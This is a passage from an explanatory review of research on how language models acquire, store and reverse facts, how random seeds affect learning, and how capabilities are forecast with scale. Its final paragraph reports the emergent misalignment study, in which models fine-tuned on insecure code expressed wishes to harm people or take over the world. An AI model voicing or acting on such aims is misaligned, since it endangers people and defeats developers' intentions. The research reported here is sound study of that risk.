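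The models answered only 9.7% of these questions correctly. A larger model trained on the biographies 1,350 times did no better, although a fact that appears 1,350 times in a real corpus would count as common.

The training objective explains how this can happen. By the time the model reaches Anya's employer, it has read everything that comes before it in the biography, so training raises

p(Meta | Anya Briar Forger, October 2 1996, Princeton, MIT, communications).

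A question supplies only the name, so a correct answer depends on

p(Meta | Anya Briar Forger).

A model can get the first probability right and the second wrong. For instance, it might link Meta to the combination of that birth date and university, but never to Anya.

Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by using probes to predict the employer from a model's activations as it processed a biography. The predictions were right about 2% of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The birth date was the only attribute that came directly after the name, and the models answered 33% of the questions about it correctly.

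Varying the biographies changed the results dramatically.

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and in different orders | 96.6% |

After the most varied training, a probe could recover all six attributes as soon as the model had processed the name. Shuffling the sentences prevents the model from relying on whatever usually comes first, because only the name is always present.

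Replacing "she" with the full name in every sentence also helped. With one biography per person, it raised the probe's early accuracy for the employer from about 2% to over 50%. Gottesman and colleagues had found that models more often recall facts that appear with both names written out, and this experiment suggests that writing out the names is part of the reason.

Two further results make it harder to predict recall from counts. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also correctly answered more questions about the others, whose biographies had not changed. So how well a model recalls a fact can depend on how the text presents other facts. The timing of the questions also mattered. When the researchers mixed the questions about half the people into the original training, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions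 about the other half, even with one biography per person.

Does the first model know where Anya worked? It can supply the answer if someone recites her biography up to that point, which is roughly what Calderon and colleagues mean by an encoded fact. But it can't answer a direct question, even after practice with similar questions. In Ryle's terms, it has a very narrow capacity to get something right.

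In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied a simplified version of the problem in which each fact is a pair of arbitrary tokens. Ten templates provide the contexts by generating strings of filler tokens with two slots for the pair. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in, while keeping the total number of appearances about the same.

When the templates put the slots in different places, a model that had seen each fact in only one or two templates recalled it almost perfectly in those templates but often failed in the others. Longer training didn't fix this. The problem mostly disappeared when every template had the slots in the same place, since the model could use position to find them. After 3,000 training steps, models trained with a moderate number of templates per fact did best, and those trained with the most templates caught up only later.

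The model had enough capacity to avoid these failures. Behnia and colleagues point out that some settings of the weights fit the narrow training data perfectly and also work in new templates, but training finds other settings that fit just as well. They took the layers that convert tokens to activations and back from a model trained on varied data, and froze them in a new model trained on narrow data. The new model then recalled more facts in unfamiliar templates. The training text therefore doesn't fully determine what a model learns, even when the model fits it perfectly.

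### The reversal curse

Paraphrasing a fact doesn't help a model recall it in reverse if every paraphrase puts the two halves in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each, all putting the description before the name. The model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time.

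The same pattern held for facts that put the name first. For these facts, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so the right answer was not just a close second to some other answer. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that also saw other facts in both orders.

The same model can easily reverse a fact, but only if the fact is in its prompt. Training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, but does not require it to predict A after B.

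Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in GPT-4. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is probably because text about celebrities mentions their parents much more often than text about the parents mentions the celebrities. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data.

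A failure to reverse a sentence isn't always a mistake. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". A robin is a bird, for example, but a bird need not be a robin. A fair test needs a relation with a proper inverse, such as "composed" and "was composed by".

Some remedies change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed copies. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions. They argue that more ordinary text wouldn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

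Other remedies change the training objective. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a GLM model, which has a different objective from Llama's, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. Models can therefore learn different facts from the same text when their training objectives differ.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what such remedies do inside a model. The remedies they studied hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them, so the model sometimes has to predict the first name from the second. For the celebrities in Berglund and colleagues' study, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45% or 86%, depending on the type of model. When the researchers never hid the first name, accuracy fell back to zero.

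Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe found no general "reversal" step from one to the other. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though a linear probe could have missed a more complex connection. If the entries are separate, the remedy teaches the model a second fact rather than a single, more flexible one.

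But a model can learn some reversals without being trained on them. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to text that named Alice's husband. The added sentences contain no information about marriages, but a model with a billion weights then answered up to 50% of the reversed questions, compared with almost none before.

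Ma and colleagues explain this with a proof for a very simple model, whose knowledge is in effect a table of link strengths between names. In a simplified case with one couple, the table is

| | to Alice | to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| from Alice | 1 | 1 |
| from Bob | x | 1 |

The marriage sentence sets the link from Alice to Bob, and the identity sentences set the links from each name to itself. No sentence sets x, the link from Bob to Alice. But gradient descent tends towards tables with a low nuclear norm, a measure of a table's complexity. This table's norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum, 2, when x is 1, so training fills in the missing link. The full proof shows that without the identity sentences, Bob's link to Alice ends up no stronger than his link to any other wife. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which real models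 do only approximately.

### Learning what no text states

Ma and colleagues also prove that their reversal task is equivalent to another kind of inference. Suppose a model learns that John lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan. It may answer that Mike speaks Japanese, though it was never trained on that fact.

Othello-GPT learned the state of the board, a more striking example of a model learning something its training data never stated. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on that position and whose turn it is. A model that tracks the board can use what it learned from one game in another, so training it to predict moves favors learning the board.

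Models can also piece together a fact from separate documents. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, cite experiments by Treutlein and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on scattered observations could infer the hidden structure behind them and put it into words. They also cite a later explanation for much of this behaviour, which is that fine-tuning shifts the activations by a fixed amount towards a concept the model already represents. If that explanation is right, the documents teach the model which of its existing concepts applies, rather than a new concept.

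This makes it hard to audit a training set by searching for statements, because a model could still know a fact after a developer deleted every document that stated it. Models don't make such inferences reliably, though. Yang and Park mention a finding that a model can pass standard tests for an internal picture of the world even if that picture is much less coherent than the tests suggest.

### Active and inert facts

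If new learning builds on what a model already represents, some facts should be more useful to that learning than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact active if new learning can build on it, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it in a given task.

To tell the two apart, Mehri and Schütze invented new relations by relabelling old ones. A model already knows that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is in Asia. The researchers gave each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model on sentences about an imaginary novel in which every place has an animal as its emblem. The model learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab, but no sentence stated that the animals stood for continents. They then asked the model about places that had not appeared in the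 fine-tuning, such as Munich. If the model answers "crab", it must have used what it already knew about where Munich is.

They did this with 70 relations, including companies and their headquarters, and towns and their official languages, in 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. All the models learned every emblem they were taught, but how well they did on new places or companies varied a great deal between relations.

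Before the fine-tuning, the researchers had measured how easily a linear probe could read each original relation from the model's activations. For the continents, they trained the probe on other places, then tested whether it could predict "Europe" from the activations for the word "Paris". This readability strongly predicted success on the new relation. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92, so readability accounted for roughly 75% to 85% of the variation in success.

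Readable relations might simply be the ones that models know best, or the ones about famous places. Mehri and Schütze therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure whether more readable relations tend to do better after controlling for these other properties.

| Predictor of success on the new relation | Range of correlations across the 11 models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
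| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall, frequency, and numbers of answers and training examples | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The frequency control is approximate because the researchers counted names in one public text collection, not in each model's own training data. The choice of labels made almost no difference in the one model they tested for this. The correlation was still between 0.91 and 0.93 when they replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories.

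The main correlation is less surprising than it first looks, because the probe and the fine-tuned model had to solve the same problem. The probe learned from some places how to sort others into groups, and fine-tuning trained the model to do the same with animals as the group names. The probe would have scored the same if its labels had been "crab" and "zebra". The correlation therefore means that when a simple classifier can solve a problem using a model's existing activations, fine-tuning usually solves it too.

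The experiment also shows that recall is a poorer guide. A model may correctly say that a company has its headquarters in London and still fail to use that fact when it learns something new about companies based there. One possible reason is that it works out the answer only after reading "is headquartered in", and the emblem question never prompts it to do so. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had this problem more severely: they couldn't name Anya's employer until they had read most of her biography.

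The models' mistakes provide further evidence. If a model gives Munich a zebra, it has in effect put Munich in Asia. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of such mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the mistakes. The original model's top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The probe predicts better here too, but most of the mistakes remain unexplained. Mehri and Schütze didn't change how readable a relation was, so they haven't shown that readability makes new learning succeed.

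### What a model half knows

Earlier knowledge also affects how quickly a model learns ordinary facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 800 medical terms and their codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times, with random variation in its answers. If the model was right at least once, they counted it as having latent knowledge of that code. This knowledge shows up in the model's outputs, though rarely, unlike the hidden knowledge that probes detect.

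The model saw all 800 codes equally often. It learned 98.4% of the codes it had latent knowledge of, after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, and 69.7% of the others, after an average of 11.4 passes. With adjustment for how common the terms and codes were in medical literature, latent knowledge made the model about 2.7 times as likely, on average, to learn a code at any given point. This is a strong effect, but it was measured in only one model and for one kind of fact.

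Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on 400 codes from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on others they had left out. Of 379 left-out codes that it initially got wrong, it got 22 right at some point during training. It was much more likely to do so where it had latent knowledge. They call this generalisation, but code numbers are mostly arbitrary, so the model can't have worked them out from the codes it was taught. It seems more likely that the training made it better at producing codes it already half knew.

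Training also led the model to make errors on gene-function codes it already knew. Of the 43 codes it knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point, and most of those 24 were not in the training data. Latent knowledge helped the model learn a code but did not detectably protect against losing it, though 43 codes are too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Same text, different seeds

Models trained on the same text by the same method can still turn out differently by chance. Yang and Park trained 278 small models that differed only in their random seed. The training statements gave facts about 5,175 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, and identified each city by a code number without giving its coordinates.

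Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from both groups, so a model could do well only if it had placed them all on one map.

At the end of pretraining, the models' losses were all within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing gives 0.06. Yang and Park count any score up to 0.205 as a failure, because even models that had never seen the two groups together could score almost that high. By this standard, 216 of the 278 models failed, although most of them had learned the training examples well.

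The small differences in loss explain little of this. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 best on the test, about as many as expected by chance. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 models from the point in pretraining at which each had first reached the same loss, and the results still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Random variation in fine-tuning mattered less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for about 74% of the variation when they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each.

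Yang and Park tested whether some starting weights are better than others, in which case a developer could reuse them. They combined the starting weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from every other seed. Neither the weights nor the data order of a successful model gave an advantage in other combinations, so its success depended on the particular pairing.

### Moving a representation from one model to another

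Yang and Park suspected that the seeds had led the models to represent the cities differently, so they changed the representations directly. In one experiment, they fed each city's true coordinates into the model's activations throughout training, and accuracy on the test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they gave each city another city's coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct coordinates and not just from an extra label for each city.

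In another, they took one of the best models as a teacher and two poor models as pupils. They trained each pupil on ordinary pretraining text with an added penalty,

‖h₅(pupil) − h₅(teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is a model's list of activations after its fifth layer. The penalty is the squared distance between the two lists, so it pulls the pupil's internal representation towards the teacher's. They kept it on during fine-tuning. The pupils then scored 0.28 and 0.27, which is well below the 0.90 for true coordinates but above the threshold for real success.

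Pupils trained instead to copy the teacher's predictions scored only 0.07. They gave almost the same outputs as the teacher on the pretraining text but had not gained its ability to learn the new task. This makes it hard to assess a model from its answers alone, because two models that agree on nearly everything they have been taught can differ greatly in what they could learn next.

Yang and Park also trained models on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps. Later fine-tuning on the missing relations did not join the maps, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold. As with Allen-Zhu and Li's questions, the same information helped much less when the models saw it late. Training the models to copy the representation of a teacher model that had learned the cities together did join the maps.

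The researchers also ran a check on real language models from the open Pythia family, using ten seeds at each of two sizes. They taught the models which invented city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in, then asked which country a person lived in. Training included such questions for only 240 of the people. On the other 160, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger ones.

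At the smaller size, copying a strong model's activations raised the weakest model from 0.22 to 0.40. A control for the effect of the penalty itself, which held the weakest model's activations close to their original values, gave only 0.26. Copying also beat this control in 22 of 24 settings at the larger size, but only in the deepest layers tested. The Pythia result supports the idea that useful representations can be transferred. However, the researchers chose deeper layers and a weaker penalty after an earlier attempt at shallower layers had failed, so the result needs repeating with settings fixed in advance.

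Mehri and Schütze's findings might suggest an easy way to spot a good seed by checking how readable the relevant facts are. Yang and Park tried something similar, using a linear probe to read the answer to the new task from each model before fine-tuning. The 10% of models with the best readings included 7 of the 15 best performers, which is much better than chance but fewer than half. The two results are compatible because readability seems to predict well which relations a given model can build on, but less well which of many similar models will succeed on one task.

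### From small worlds to large models

Most of these models are tiny, and their training text is nothing like the web. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defends using invented biographies to study knowledge on the grounds that no fact in them follows from another, so a correct answer has to come from memory. It also cites evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large models do. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their results held with 20 million invented people and a model with a billion weights, and that another group confirmed them in a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion weights.

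The comparison is less direct for common facts. The web describes London in countless wordings and orders, so a large model learning about London resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's best-trained models. The single fixed biography is a better match for a fact that appears on one page, or on many copies of that page. Counting those copies separately would make the fact look much better supported than it is.

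Large models still show a milder form of the reversal problem. When the models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to produce a reversed answer, they could often still recognise it. Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned models, by contrast, gave the right name no more probability than a random one. The reversed knowledge was completely absent in that experiment, but a large model trained on far more varied text may have it and only have difficulty retrieving it.

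The evidence on seeds is the hardest to extend to large models. The cities task was designed so that success depended on a single shared map, and nothing in the pretraining text strongly favoured the kind of map the new task needed. A large model trained on varied text may have many ways to reach the same answer, which could make its seed matter less. Van der Wal and colleagues' finding that the Pythia seeds behave consistently on most measures suggests this, but Yang and Park's 278 models also had nearly identical losses, and their seeds still mattered. Settling the question would require pretraining a large model several times with different seeds and fine-tuning every copy on the same new task, which the cost makes unlikely for the largest models.

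## Forecasts of capabilities that appear with scale

Developers can't afford to pretrain their largest models several times, so they predict how those models will turn out by training much smaller ones, measuring them and extrapolating. This works well for the loss, the penalty for failing to predict the next token, but is less reliable for abilities such as adding large numbers or solving maths problems.

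### A smooth loss and sudden abilities

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. The most widely used one for the loss is

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Researchers fit the other five numbers to the results of small training runs. One of these, e, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, at a rate set by α, and the third shrinks as the training text grows, at a rate set by β. If α is 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the second term but doesn't change the third, so a huge model trained on little text will still have a high loss.

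Researchers often combine N and D into compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training, which is roughly 6 × N × D. Scaling laws for the loss have held while compute grew more than ten-million-fold.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe abilities that don't follow such smooth curves. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and say that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights. In the LaMDA family, the rise came at 68 billion.

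This account of emergence combines two claims, that the ability appears suddenly and that nobody could have predicted it. Either can be true without the other. Water freezes suddenly but at a predictable temperature, while a share price can drift gradually to a level nobody expected.

Another of their examples is a failed prediction about the Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. But PaLM, a model of much the same design with 540 billion weights, later did better than chance.

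### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer has n tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^n. The table shows the case where n is 10.

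| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

As models get larger, researchers who give credit only for perfect answers will see almost no progress at first and then a rapid rise, even though counting wrong tokens would show progress from the start. A short test makes the rise look even more abrupt, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering each question perfectly will score zero on a hundred-question test about 90% of the time.

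The researchers acknowledge that mistakes in real answers aren't independent, but GPT-3's arithmetic results closely followed the predicted pattern. When they counted wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

The researchers also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires the model's answer to match the correct answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately made image classifiers that improved smoothly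 seem to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six of the tasks they called emergent, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not yet improved. But they pointed out that they couldn't predict from this at what size the scores would rise.

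An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so someone who relies on a model for phone numbers will see a sudden improvement even if the model's accuracy on each digit rises gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one scoring rule and improves smoothly under another, which is partly a question of how to define the word.

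Other jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and C-Eval, two large collections of exam questions, began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model can't solve at all unless it has enough layers. This ability does appear suddenly, but anyone who knew the minimum number of layers could predict which models would fail.

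Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim only that some of the reported examples of emergent abilities are products of the analysis. They don't deny that some abilities may be emergent. They also say little about chance, but Zhao and colleagues found tasks on which the random seed affected whether an ability appeared gradually or suddenly.

### Why smooth scores can be hard to predict

Scoring rules are only part of what makes forecasting difficult. If they were the only difficulty, a researcher could extrapolate the accuracy per token and convert it into a score, so a forecast of 0.9 in the earlier example would become a score of 0.35. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why this doesn't work for multiple-choice tests.

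Suppose a model has to choose the capital of the United Kingdom from London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, and gives London a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each of the other cities 0.2, but wrongly if it gives Edinburgh 0.5. Even a forecaster who predicts the probability of London perfectly therefore also needs to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers to know whether the model will answer correctly.

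The probabilities of the wrong options usually rise with scale too. As models get larger, they might learn that the answer is a British city before they learn which one, and so give higher probabilities to both London and Edinburgh. But the researchers found that the probability of the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude between cases where the right option had the same probability.

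Researchers tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how strongly the results on each question correlated with compute. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

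The Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options. The same score had removed the jumps in the 2023 study, so changing the scoring rule can make an ability look less sudden without making it easy to predict.

Problems that require a written answer have no fixed set of wrong options, but forecasts of how well models will solve them are still limited. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted a scaling law to the rate at which models in the Pythia family solved school maths problems. They then used models trained with less compute to predict the result of the one trained with the most. The forecasts became reliable only when at least one of the models used for prediction had been trained with about a hundredth or more of the target model's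 compute.

### Forecasting methods in 2026

Poor settings may explain some failures of small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million weights to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law when they tried only four combinations at each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a researcher who tunes small models carelessly may conclude that they can't be used to predict anything about larger ones.

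Lourie and colleagues defend small experiments more than they criticise them, but they warn that small errors in the fitted law grow when researchers extrapolate it. They also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. To predict abilities from loss, they assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss. Yang and Park's city models are a difficult case for that assumption, because they had the same training text and almost the same loss but differed greatly in what they could learn next.

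Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast scores more directly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they estimate how high a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can score after further training. They collected the scores of about 7,000 models and fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of them. For example, the curve for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, is at 56% for 10^24 FLOPs. The curve shows developers what score is achievable, but it doesn't predict how a particular model will score.

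The researchers tested curves fitted to older models on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard maths problems, too many newer models beat the curve, because training methods had improved. The tests covered only amounts of compute that the older models had reached, so they show how well a curve stays accurate over time, but not how well it extrapolates to larger models.

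Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to learn how progress on a task tends to look from the histories of other models' training runs, rather than choosing a curve in advance. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicts the scores in the rest of it. Its inputs include the probabilities a model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text, because two models can have the same average loss but predict different tokens poorly.

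The network was more accurate than a standard curve, even though the researchers gave only the curve the true future loss. But the scores in these runs often don't change much. On MMLU, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, while always guessing the average score from its training data gave an error of only 3.9. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the errors were 5.3 and 7.0.

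A model that can't yet solve a problem may still be good at predicting the tokens of a written solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model). They combine measures such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses, and can give more weight to rare words or to points where the model is uncertain. Their rankings of 18 models on reasoning tests had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss on ordinary web text.

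They also trained very small models on each of 25 collections of text and used the method to help predict which collections would produce the best model with a billion weights. The method was as accurate as directly testing small models and used about a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer can use it to find which text is better for a set of tasks, but not which passages a model will learn a particular ability from.

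van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with tests on which small models score close to zero. A row of zeros gives a forecaster no trend to extend. The researchers therefore make the test easier by revealing part of a worked solution, and measure how the score depends on both the model's size and the size of the hint. In simplified form, their law is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

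where σ is the same S-shaped function as in a linear probe, C is the logarithm (base 10) of compute, and H is the fraction of the solution revealed. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6. Revealing half the solution then adds 3 to the sum, which has the same effect as using about 30 times as much compute. The researchers fit the three constants to small models with many sizes of hint, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do without help. The full law also allows for a minimum and a maximum score.

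The researchers tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained to study scaling. On school maths problems, the models scored close to zero until about 10^22 FLOPs, a pattern that Wei and colleagues call emergent. The researchers predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs using only models trained with up to 10^20. For this forecast, the hints came from a stronger model that influenced the choice of each token. The large model solved 25.9% of the problems, within 3 percentage points of the prediction, whereas an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. So whether an ability is predictable depends on what forecasters measure as well as on the model.

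In another case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the model with 32 billion weights would score almost 100% on competition maths. It scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by only 3 points. Chance still affects these forecasts, though. For Delphi, the average error across forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when the researchers used only the original training runs, most of which had a single seed for each amount of compute.

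The methods answer different questions, so their errors aren't directly comparable.

| Method | How far ahead it was tested | Error | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive scaling | Newer models, but no more compute than before | Within 2 points of the intended 98% on four of six benchmarks | Scores from thousands of models |
| Neural predictor | From the first fifth of a training run to the end | 2.0 points on average, against 3.6 for a standard curve | Early scores on the task |
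| Proxy metrics | Up to 18 times the compute | About half that of existing alternatives | Expert solutions |
| Hinted scaling laws | 1,000 times the compute in the main Delphi forecast | Median of 4.3 points across model families, against 21 for a standard curve | Worked solutions or a stronger model |

### Average scores and particular abilities

Forecasts of average performance can be accurate even when forecasts of individual abilities are not. Hu and colleagues note that averages over many tasks tend to follow smooth curves, while individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse as models grow. Suppose a test suite has 60 tasks and a model's average score rises by one point. Every task may have improved by one point, or one task may have gone from 0% to 60% while the others stayed the same. A forecast of the average could be off by only one point and still miss the 60-point gain on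 that task.

Averaging across questions doesn't remove every error, either. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong answers don't cancel out, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the score.

The average may be of little use to someone worried about a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. A hinted forecast could help, but only if someone had already thought of the ability, written a test for it and supplied worked solutions. Wei and colleagues point out that nobody is likely to know everything a model can do in response to a prompt. Forecasting methods can make results on a known test more predictable without revealing which tests are missing. They also forecast only abilities, and a model may have dispositions that no test of ability would reveal.

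### Stored facts and derived answers

A capability lets a model answer many questions correctly, including some whose answers appear in no training document. For example, there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A model might have memorised some of their sums, but if it can add any pair, it must have learned something more general than a list. How often an answer appears in the training text therefore predicts recall better than it predicts abilities like addition, as Ruis and colleagues' results also suggested.

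Learning facts and learning methods may also depend on scale for different reasons. Wei and colleagues suggest that more weights could help a model memorise facts, while a calculation with many successive steps might need a model with many layers. A model can also write out intermediate steps and use them as input for the next ones. In the paper's examples, doing this before answering maths problems helped only models trained with about 10^23 FLOPs or more.

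Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this difference. They estimated the best scores that models with 13 billion weights could reach in 2022 and 2026. On hard maths problems, the best score rose from 3% to 94%. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Better training seems to have made small models much better at solving problems without giving them everything that larger models know. The comparison is imperfect because MMLU-Pro also requires some reasoning and many developers have concentrated on maths.

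A mathematical result from 2026 shows how far a derived answer can go beyond the training text. The Jacobian conjecture is about functions that turn several numbers into several others using only polynomials. It states that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere for such a function, another polynomial function can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

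The problem had been open for decades, so the model must have worked out the counterexample rather than recalled it from a published solution. Its weights must have held enough algebra and enough search skill to find the counterexample, but they need not have already held the counterexample itself. The counterexample follows logically from ordinary algebra, as does every theorem of algebra, and a model can know the basic rules without having all the theorems stored.

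With more ordinary questions, it is harder to tell whether a model derived an answer or remembered it. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models recall facts they had encoded but couldn't state directly. A right answer after long reasoning may therefore come from a new inference, a recalled fact, or both. Asking the model to answer immediately helps somewhat, but with a yes-or-no question about the conjecture, it could guess correctly half the time. Asking for the counterexample itself would test recall much better.

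The answer may also change from one model to the next. The counterexample has now been published, so later models may train on it. A successor to Fable could then give the same counterexample from memory without being able to find it on its own.

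## Fine-tuning data with effects that readers do not foresee

A forecast of a capability starts from an existing test, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test, on subjects that are absent from the training data. Researchers call such a change a side effect. In the best-known cases, a person could read every training example and still not expect the result.

### Insecure code

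In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security holes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the code concerned either. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend, and "emergent" here means that it spreads beyond the subject of the training data, not that it appears in larger models.

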